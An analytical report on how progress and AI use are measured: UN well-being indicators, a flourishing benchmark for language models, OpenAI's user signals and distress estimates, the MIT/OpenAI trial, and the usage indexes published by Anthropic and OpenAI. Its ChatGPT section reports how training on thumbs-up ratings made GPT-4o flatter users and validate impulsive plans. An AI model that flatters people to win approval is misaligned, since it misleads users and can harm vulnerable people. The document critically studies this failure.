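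Nussbaum is right that some indicators should be mandatory, since a government should not be able to drop violence against women because a consultation showed little interest. Beyond that minimum, Sen has the better argument, especially when technology is changing quickly. A list written in 2020 would probably have left out reliance on a machine for advice. Nussbaum's position is also less rigid than it sounds, because she treats her list as open to revision and lets each country decide how to put it into practice. The UN group came close to combining the two views, with a common dashboard that countries can tailor and experts can revise.

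### The talks so far

The General Assembly opened its talks on 7 May 2026, the day the group presented its report, and governments soon disagreed about who should control the list. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that renegotiating the indicators in the Assembly would be unproductive, and wanted the UN Statistical Commission, where national statisticians meet, to refine them. Pakistan questioned why the group had placed peace, human rights and respect for the planet above everything else, and argued that the group's measures of them were too narrow.

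Much of the disagreement is about money. Lenders and donors use national income to decide which countries get cheap loans, and many middle-income countries want broader indicators to count as well. Canada, Australia and New Zealand replied that other indices already serve that purpose. Pakistan asked how the indicators would be weighted before they affected access to finance. The question matters because once loans depend on the dashboard, finance ministers will have a reason to care how statistics offices count poverty or unemployment.

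Spain and Guyana led the talks at first. In July, Spain asked for written contributions and received more than 160. The resulting paper of 4 September records broad support for a limited set of comparable indicators that countries can adapt. Some contributors want no headline figure, some want a few, and others want one composite index. Spain and Malaysia have led the talks since 10 November, and they plan detailed discussions followed by negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. The expert group wanted countries to set up national dashboards by 2027, which now looks ambitious.

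### Judging AI by dimensions of flourishing

Researchers can apply a list of this kind to AI without waiting for the General Assembly. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), by Elizabeth Hilliard and colleagues, proposes a benchmark that scores language models on seven dimensions of a good life. It has 1,229 questions, and other language models grade many of the answers. Like the HDI, it combines its scores with a geometric mean. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100, and the models did worst on faith, character and meaning.

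Six of the benchmark's seven dimensions, such as close relationships and financial stability, match those of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. The seventh is faith and spirituality. The benchmark comes from Gloo, a company that makes technology for churches and other religious organisations. Many people would disagree about whether faith belongs on the list, and including it has a large effect on the result. A model that scored 80 on the other six dimensions and 35 on faith would get 71 overall, compared with 80 without the faith dimension.

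The scores are also a behaviour measure, because they describe how a model answers questions. A model could give excellent answers to test questions about friendship while its users saw less of their friends.

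## ChatGPT's user signals: ratings, return visits and signs of distress

Gloo's benchmark grades a model's answers to test questions, while OpenAI can also see how people respond to ChatGPT's answers in real use. It records which replies users rate up or down and how often they return, and in October 2025 it estimated how many of them write messages that suggest a mental health emergency. Six months earlier, OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT because of its good ratings and frequent return visits, and had to withdraw it within days.

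### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. When a user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". It also encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem came partly from how the company had used users' ratings.

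OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes its own replies to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the weight of each signal, so the total reward works like a composite index.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. For example, suppose a frank reply gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from user ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have 20% of the weight, the frank reply has the higher combined score, 0.74 to 0.66. If they have 40%, the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.68.

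Suppose two teams each add a signal that favours flattery to this extent, and each signal gets 20% of the weight. Each looks harmless when its team tests it alone, but together they change which reply scores highest. OpenAI described a similar problem after it changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, though each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Ratings are a reasonable indicator when people use them only to monitor the model, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Once OpenAI trained the model on them, the training rewarded anything that earns a thumbs-up, including flattery. This is an example of Goodhart's law, though nobody was trying to cheat.

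OpenAI's automated tests of the new version of ChatGPT generally looked good. So did its A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) spoke to more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the test preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

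The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed. It thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate people, and set up an internal messaging channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few experts' sense that something was off. It went with the numbers, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

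After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It had already promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Testing for sycophancy is the better remedy, because people can stay satisfied with flattery for a long time.

OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, and it was more balanced than HH. But it dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how common such crises are,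 or how many would have happened anyway. OpenAI couldn't have answered either question at the time, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

### Return visits as a sign of benefit

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". This makes sense, since a padded answer keeps people longer than a clear one. But the company also tracks whether people come back every day, week or month, and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them.

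There is a good case for using return visits as an indicator. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks on reading a reply, whereas a return visit comes after they have had a chance to act on it. Someone who repeats ChatGPT's explanation of their lab results to a doctor and learns that it was wrong has a reason not to ask again. People can also switch easily to a rival chatbot, so those who stay presumably find ChatGPT useful.

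However, return visits failed in April for the same reason as ratings. HH brought people back more often, and OpenAI decided within three days that it was a worse product. A longer A/B test might have shown most people tiring of the flattery, but some remained attached to GPT-4o long after April. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, and some protested that its replacement was cold, as Fortune (2026) reported. Their daily visits would look the same whether they were getting real comfort from the model or had become dependent on it.

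Return visits can also fall when ChatGPT works well. OpenAI noted in its August statement that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and the same applies to visits. Someone who wants help preparing for one difficult conversation with a boss may not need to come back the next day. If an agent does a week's errands after a single request, the user has fewer reasons to open the app.

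OpenAI could have put more weight on whether people did what they came for, but its August statement includes no way to measure this. Return visits are easy to count, and the company had been counting them since early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement firm. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time because researchers did not see why it mattered whether people used their work.

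Reporting since then suggests that the number of regular users has weighed heavily in product decisions. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional beliefs. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December Altman declared a "code red" and called for "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback of the kind that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. The signals had also given daily usage what one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump".

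Much of GPT-4o's training used people's choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. According to a passage of the same article, excerpted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. People came back more often to a model that was not much more capable, so it is hard to treat the extra visits as a sign that it was more useful.

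The Information reported in early 2026 that user growth had slowed after GPT-5's release, and that OpenAI's leaders told investors two updates had restored it. Those updates made the model warmer but also better at work tasks, so either change could explain the recovery. User numbers did not decide everything, since OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o despite the protests. By late 2025, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals.

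The risk is greatest when return visits are a target, because a manager who has to raise daily users by 5% by December has little reason to ask why people are coming back. When return visits are one indicator among several, a rise is a reason to investigate.

### Counting people in distress

OpenAI published its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. More than 800 million people were then using ChatGPT each week, so even a tiny share of users is a large number of people, as Platformer pointed out.

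| Sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI does not appear to have updated these shares, and they may well have changed, because it has changed its models several times since. By August 2026 it had more than a billion active users, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, a billion users would include 700,000 people in the first group and 1.5 million in each of the others.

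Some people belong to more than one of the three groups, so the total for October 2025 is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 3 million, if they don't overlap at all. The figures cover only one week. If the same people show signs of distress every week, the yearly total is about the same, but if they are mostly different people, it is many times higher.

Choosing the wrong base for a percentage can cause even larger errors. Fortune estimated that the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o every day were about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the number of daily users in the hundreds of millions. The same 0.1% of the 910 million weekly users that The Information reported would be 910,000 people.

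#### Where OpenAI drew the lines

OpenAI wrote detailed guides that describe each kind of conversation, and outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. It started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies and are often severe. It made no separate category for depression, reasoning that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours but keeps up with friends and work would not count.

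The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Someone who writes that they can't see a future for themselves might therefore count towards the second figure but not the first. The share of users who meet the looser definition must be at least 0.15% and could be much higher, but OpenAI did not publish it.

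Even with a fixed definition, the estimate depends on how readily the detection system flags a conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms to find most real cases. Suppose 800,000 of 800 million users, or 0.1%, really are in crisis. The table compares three invented detectors.

| Detector | People in crisis flagged | Other people flagged | Apparent share of users in crisis |
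|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: finds 50% of cases, wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 other people | 400,000 | 80,000 | 0.06% |
| Medium: finds 80%, wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 640,000 | 800,000 | 0.18% |
| Loose: finds 95%, wrongly flags 1 in 200 | 760,000 | 4 million | 0.59% |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten for the same users. Even the medium detector flags more people who are not in crisis than people who are. OpenAI did not say whether it had corrected its published shares for such errors. It warned that changes in its methods could alter the estimates substantially, and that future figures may not be comparable with these.

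#### What the clinicians agreed on

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. OpenAI reported that the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. It gave no figure for how often clinicians would agree with its system about whether a user was psychotic or suicidal, which is what the estimates depend on.

Agreement of 71% to 77% is also less impressive than it sounds, because some of it would happen by chance. Two clinicians who each called half of the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, and if they each called a fifth undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI described the clinicians' consistency as "fair", which seems right.

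OpenAI reported that its October update to GPT-5 handled conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems much better, but the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. In real conversations, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines had become 65% less common since the August version of GPT-5. The largest improvement was on an automated test, where the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% for the August version to 92.6%, according to *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). That means 90% fewer failures.

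The last figure overstates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. The August version was bound to do poorly on it, and a new model that was no better overall but failed on different cases would have scored higher. The clinicians' 39% is more trustworthy, although OpenAI chose those conversations too.

All three measure behaviour, and a better reply may not lead to a better outcome for the user. The shares of users in distress also don't show how ChatGPT affects people, because some of any 800 million people will have psychosis or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot. A rising share could mean that ChatGPT is making more people ill, or that more people who were already ill trust it enough to confide in it. The share could also fall because people are better, or because they have stopped mentioning their distress to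 an app that may alert their parents.

The count also leaves out people who are vulnerable but show no signs yet. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That range measures vulnerability rather than current signs, so it doesn't contradict the 0.07%, but it may better indicate how many people a flattering model could harm.

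### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers have to assign ChatGPT use at random to learn how it affects people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 American adults used GPT-4o for 28 days. The team asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day and paid them $100 for finishing.

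The team randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, others got a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest got a daily non-personal topic, such as how historical events shaped technology. Participants filled in standard questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that is compulsive or interferes with their lives.

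| Outcome and scale | Average at the start | Engaging voice compared with text | Heavier daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | 2.22 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with other people (0 to 5) | 3.23 | +0.03 (could be chance) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | 1.45 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | 1.20 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The third column compares people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time. The last column gives the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily use, roughly a typical difference between participants. All these effects are small. Loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77, about 25 times the difference linked to heavier use. The clearest result is for dependence, but a rise of 0.10 from a low starting point is modest.

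People who used the engaging voice were less lonely, less dependent on the chatbot and showed less problematic use than people who used text. The neutral voice also did better than text on average, but heavy users of the neutral voice had less contact with other people and more problematic use than heavy users of text. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot.

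These comparisons hold daily minutes equal, so they leave out any effect the engaging voice had by keeping people talking longer. People with that voice chose to spend 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, against 4.4 for people using text. If heavier use does harm, the table makes the engaging voice look better than it was.

The trial can't show whether heavier use does harm, because the researchers did not assign how long people talked. They did allow for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and finish the month lonelier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries summarised the trial as finding that the people with the worst outcomes were "simply those who used ChatGPT the most". This describes the result accurately, but readers could easily take it to mean that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

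The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Over the month, participants on average became slightly less lonely and had slightly less contact with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial can therefore compare voice with text, but it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled are in the results. The rest dropped out or broke rules, such as the one against missing three days in a row. If people who felt worse were more likely to give up, the remaining group would look healthier than the full group that enrolled.

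#### What a trial this size would miss

The trial was far too small to detect rare harms. If its participants resembled ChatGPT's users in general, one or two of the 981 would have shown signs of emotional reliance in a given week, and probably at most one would have shown signs of psychosis or mania. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of emotional reliance from 0.15% to 0.30%.

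A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked for strong attachment in ordinary use by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveying more than 4,000 users. Most conversations had no emotional content, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those that did. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary of both studies, warns that averages across the platform may hide effects on such a small group.

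OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could run a large enough trial, because its A/B tests already assign users to different versions of ChatGPT. It could compare the share of people showing signs of distress in each group, along with ratings and return visits. The distress detector could be imperfect, as long as it made the same errors in both groups. If OpenAI had done this with a large enough group in April 2025, it would have had a measure of distress to weigh against the return visits.

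Neither study included anyone under 18. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has safeguards for teenagers and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. That average could hide heavy use by the teenagers the states are worried about. If 2% of teenagers spent four hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 10 minutes, the average would be 14.6 minutes. OpenAI could settle the point by publishing the share of teenagers who spend more than one, two and four hours a day on ChatGPT, much as statisticians report the share of people below several poverty lines.

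## Usage indexes published by AI companies

Besides its estimates of distress, OpenAI regularly publishes figures on what people use ChatGPT for, and Anthropic does the same for its Claude models. Anthropic has released several editions of the Anthropic Economic Index since 2025, and OpenAI launched OpenAI Signals in February 2026. Both companies offer these figures as evidence for decisions about jobs, training and policy.

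### How Anthropic builds its index

For the January 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) took a random sample of 1 million conversations from Claude.ai, the version that individuals use, and another 1 million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All of them came from about one week in November 2025. Claude read each transcript and answered a fixed set of questions about it, including which work task it most resembled. The tasks came from O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation down into its tasks. The company then added up the answers and left out any group with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts, to protect users' privacy.

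The Claude.ai sample included more than 3,000 work tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. Fixing software errors alone accounted for 6%.

This method classifies conversations by task, not by the user's job. Education and library work was the second-largest category on Claude.ai, with 15% of conversations, but Anthropic explains that most of these were requests for help with coursework or for teaching materials. A student who asks for help with an essay therefore adds to the total for teaching occupations.

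Claude also classifies whether each user handed over a task (automation) or worked on it with Claude (augmentation). In August 2025 automation led by 49% to 47%, and in November augmentation led by 52% to 45%. Anthropic suggests that new product features may explain the change. But it had also switched to a newer Claude model for classification, and it had found earlier that different models can classify the same conversations differently. It describes these differences as modest, but even a modest one could have reversed the two-point lead in August.

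### The five primitives

The January edition added five measures that Anthropic calls economic primitives.

| Primitive | What Claude estimates | Result for Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | How long the task takes a person alone and with Claude | 3.1 hours alone, 15 minutes with Claude |
| Skill | Years of schooling needed to understand the request and the reply, and whether the user could have done the task alone | About 14 years for software requests, 9 for everyday personal tasks |
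| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal use | 46%, 19% and 35% |
| Autonomy | How much the user lets Claude decide, from 1 to 5 | About 3.5 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% |

To check the new classifiers, Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts it had permission to read because users had sent feedback on them. It revised or dropped the questions that worked badly. It claims only that the remaining measures are "directionally accurate", meaning that a higher score usually reflects a real difference. They are accurate enough to show that Claude fails more often at software development (61% success) than at everyday personal tasks (78%), but not for a calculation that needs the true success rate.

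If Claude correctly recognised 95% of successful conversations but also counted 30% of failures as successes, a measured success rate of 67% would mean a true rate of 57%. Claude can see only the transcript, so a letter disputing a parking fine counts as a success if it looks finished, even if the council rejects it a month later.

### Counting the failures

Anthropic had earlier estimated that widespread use of AI could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade, which it said would be about double the trend rate. For each task, its economists compared the time a person needs alone with the time needed with Claude, and took the logarithm of the ratio. They weighted these gains by each task's share of wages and added them up. They assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the data.

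The original estimate of 1.8 points treated every task as a success. In the January edition, Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by its success rate. If a report takes an hour alone and ten minutes with Claude, the gain is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79, and multiplying it by a success rate of 67% gives 1.20. Correcting every task this way cut the estimate to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API, where only 49% of tasks succeeded.

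An equally defensible correction would count the time lost when Claude fails, since the worker in this example has then spent ten minutes and still has to spend the hour. The average time per report is then about 30 minutes, so the worker is twice as fast instead of six times as fast. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.7, so the gain falls by 61% instead of 33%. Anthropic points out that its own method would be right if workers used Claude only for the parts of a task that it does well, but workers don't always know in advance which parts those are.

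The estimate also depends on whether faster work on one task makes up for slow work on another. A teacher who plans lessons in half the time still spends the same hours in the classroom. The gain shrinks if tasks like classroom teaching are bottlenecks, and grows if workers can shift their time towards the tasks that AI speeds up most.

| Assumption | Extra productivity growth, percentage points a year |
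|---|---|
| Every task succeeds | 1.8 |
| Failed tasks count | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Every task succeeds, but slow tasks are bottlenecks | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Failed tasks count and slow tasks are bottlenecks | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Every task succeeds, and workers shift towards the faster tasks | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Every task succeeds, and rare tasks count too | About 5 |

The last row comes from a footnote. For the other estimates, Anthropic ignored any task with fewer than 200 conversations in its sample of a million. Including rarer tasks would have raised the estimate to about 5 points because more tasks would have counted as faster. Anthropic chose 200 because that threshold reproduced the 1.8 points it had published before, from a smaller sample in which rare tasks dropped out anyway. The new sample therefore doesn't independently confirm the old figure, although readers of the headline summary could think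 it does.

Workers report much smaller gains than Claude estimates. Claude's estimate is that it speeds up tasks that need a high-school education by a factor of 9 and tasks that need a college degree by a factor of 12. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US adults who use AI at work. Only 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's own staff. Some of the difference may arise because workers use other AI products or count the time they spend checking the result. But if most workers who use AI don't notice even a fourfold speedup, the estimates in the table are probably too high for the way people were using AI in late 2025.

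### The June 2026 edition

By 2026 many people were using Claude through agents that work for long periods on their own, such as Claude Code for programming and Cowork for office tasks. So for the June edition, Anthropic began sampling conversations every day instead of during a single week, and classifying what each one produced, such as a report, a recipe or a piece of code. About 93% of conversations in chat and Cowork produced something it could classify.

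Daily sampling shows how much results can depend on the week chosen. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The share of personal conversations also rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, as people turn from business letters to medical questions and emotional support.

An index based only on chat would understate how much work people now hand over to AI. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Across all conversations, users gave Claude 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code on a five-point scale.

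#### The survey of 9,700 users

The June edition also included the first results of a survey that Anthropic launched in April, which linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. Most respondents said that AI had improved the speed (86%), scope (82%) and quality (69%) of their work. About two thirds said that they learn more with AI, and 57% that it makes their skills more valuable. About 10% thought it likely that they would lose their own job within a year, and over a third saw a more than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs.

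The respondents are very different from the average worker. About 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and another 23% are managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% are women.

Weighting the answers by occupation would not solve the problem. If 95% of the computing workers and 82% of everyone else reported working faster, which gives the overall 86%, then giving computing workers their true 4% share would lower the result only to about 83%. A more serious problem is that Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five recent sessions. If, for every 100 people who kept using Claude, another 50 had given up because it didn't help them, the share who worked faster would be 57%, not 86%.

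The survey also found that people who hand over whole tasks to Claude are more optimistic about their future pay and job prospects than people who work alongside it, and they report learning just as much. Anthropic considered whether the explanation is that enthusiasts delegate more, but the result barely changed when it controlled for how long people had used Claude. This is a weak test, because new users can be enthusiasts too. The company also accepts that people's own reports can't rule out a loss of skills. A programmer who has stopped writing code, for example, may feel better informed than before and not notice the loss until they have to code without help.

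The survey mostly measures perceptions and expectations, but it could also be used to measure outcomes. Anthropic could ask the same people a year later whether they still have their jobs and what they earn, which would show whether the optimistic delegators were right.

### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI (2026) describes Signals as a way to base public debate on data instead of anecdotes. Like Anthropic, it uses a language model to classify what people write and publishes only totals. But the two indexes differ enough that their percentages aren't directly comparable.

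| | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenAI Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversation (single exchange for the API) | Message |
| Sample | 1 million from Claude.ai and 1 million from the API in the January edition | 100,000 messages a month in the first release |
| Business use | Covered through the API | Separate series for organisations |
| Users' traits | Location, plus survey answers | Location, age as stated by the user, gender guessed from first names |

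A usage index can give very different results depending on whether it counts conversations or messages. If one chatbot conversation has 30 messages about code and another has two about a recipe, coding makes up half of the conversations but 94% of the messages.

According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the main series leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use. OpenAI also excludes people who say they are under 18 and people who have refused to let it train models on their conversations. Signals therefore can't be used to study how teenagers use ChatGPT, which matters in the states' lawsuit. Excluding people who refused training probably removes some of the most privacy-conscious users, whose conversations may well differ from those of other users.

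OpenAI does not ask users their gender, so it infers it from first names. According to the first OpenAI data guide, the company counts a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender. The comparison excludes everyone else, including people with names such as Robin. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that users with typically feminine names had become more than half of those the company could classify. This is decent evidence of a trend as long as the set of excluded names stays similar. It is weaker evidence of the actual share of users who are women, especially if the name lists work better for some countries than for others.

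OpenAI also adds a small amount of random noise to the figures to protect privacy. This makes little difference to global shares, but figures for one topic in one US state are less precise because they are based on far fewer messages.

OpenAI publishes countries' ranks instead of their amounts of use. Japan rose from 43rd to 35th in messages per person in early 2026, but readers can't tell whether people in Japan sent 5% more messages or 50% more. A country's rank can rise while its use falls, if use elsewhere falls faster.

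### What use can show about people's lives

In Anthropic's hourly data, requests for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m. This indicates when people lie awake, but not whether the advice helps them sleep. Better advice could even reduce the number of requests, just as better answers could reduce return visits to ChatGPT.

The success measure doesn't fill this gap, because it counts a warm and relevant reply to a request for emotional support as a completed task, even if the person asking has stopped calling friends.

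Usage data are more useful for deciding which outcomes to study than for measuring them. In a study with Anthropic's data, a Stanford laboratory found that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, defined as ones that affect others or are hard to undo. Conversations seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions, were the most likely to involve such tasks. Based on that result, a researcher might study legal disputes rather than email drafting, by recruiting people with a dispute, giving half of them access to an AI adviser, and finding out a few months later how their cases ended.

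### The case for publishing

The best argument for these indexes is that nobody else can produce them. Only the companies have the conversation data, and public collections are a poor substitute because they contain too much casual and creative use. Government surveys can measure how often people use AI, but few people could accurately say what share of their requests were about health or how long their last fifty tasks would have taken without AI.

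Publication also lets outsiders test the companies' claims. Economists have used Anthropic's split between automation and augmentation to study changes in employment. Readers know that the productivity estimate depends on a cut-off of 200 conversations only because Anthropic disclosed it, along with the figure of 5 points. Anthropic also published corrections that cut its headline number by a third or more, which a company interested only in marketing would have avoided.

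This is a good reason to want the indexes to continue, but it is not a reason to trust every figure in them.

### The seller picks the measures

Experts, governments and the public each have some claim to choose a country's measures of progress. An AI company's main claim to choose the measures of AI use is that it owns the data. Anthropic's team chose its five "primitives", or basic measures of AI use, with suggestions from outside researchers. It selected them for their economic relevance, how well they complement each other, and whether Claude could classify them. None of the five records whether a conversation left the user worse off.

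A dispute about OpenAI's economic research became public in December 2025. *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (eWeek, 2025), which summarises a *WIRED* report, says that the economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September. In a farewell message, he wrote that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had also left. Anonymous sources told *WIRED* that the company had become more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses and preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

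OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he added that people expect OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world.

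The spokesperson's answer doesn't address the complaint, because a company can do more research and still be selective about what it publishes. But eWeek doesn't identify any finding that OpenAI held back, and some of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. The most likely explanation is that everyone on the team could feel pressure, not that someone ordered them to hide a particular result. The complaint matters for Signals because OpenAI lists both Chatterji and Cunningham among the dataset's authors.

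Signals shows a milder form of the same pressure. OpenAI titled its two updates in the spring and summer of 2026 *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* and *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. The second treats more frequent use as adoption "deepening". A public health agency might have used the same data to study who was using ChatGPT too much.

AI companies can benefit from alarming news as well as good news. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large parts of white-collar work, and David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused the company of fear-mongering to influence regulation. A large estimate of AI's effect on the economy can support a warning about jobs and also help to sell Claude, so a figure is not necessarily reliable just because it sounds alarming.

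### What outsiders can check

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations: the Stanford laboratory, another at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, Anthropic says it believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Each group wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only categories and counts. Their contracts let them publish results that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

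METR checked one of the weakest parts of the productivity estimate, Claude's guesses about how long tasks take. The guesses correlated with the known times from an earlier study of software developers, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they are accurate. If Claude guessed twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect and every estimated speedup would be double the true one.

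The pilot also showed that the classification can easily go wrong. The wording of a question affects the answers, and nobody can read the conversations to find the mistakes. The groups could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes several causes.

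If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong. For example, it may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". When Claude sorts free-form answers into groups, two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results. In Anthropic's original tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group, but those tests covered only conversation topics. Anthropic warns against using that figure to support judgments about a user's emotions or Claude's behaviour, the judgments that matter most for well-being.

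Anthropic chose the three groups, which it already knew, and its staff made the final decision on what data to share. They removed or edited categories covering 3% to 4% of the conversations they reviewed, mostly to avoid publicising ways round Claude's safeguards. A team at Imperial College London tested whether the published data could be used to identify users, and could not identify any. Nobody outside the company did an equivalent test of whether the categories were right.

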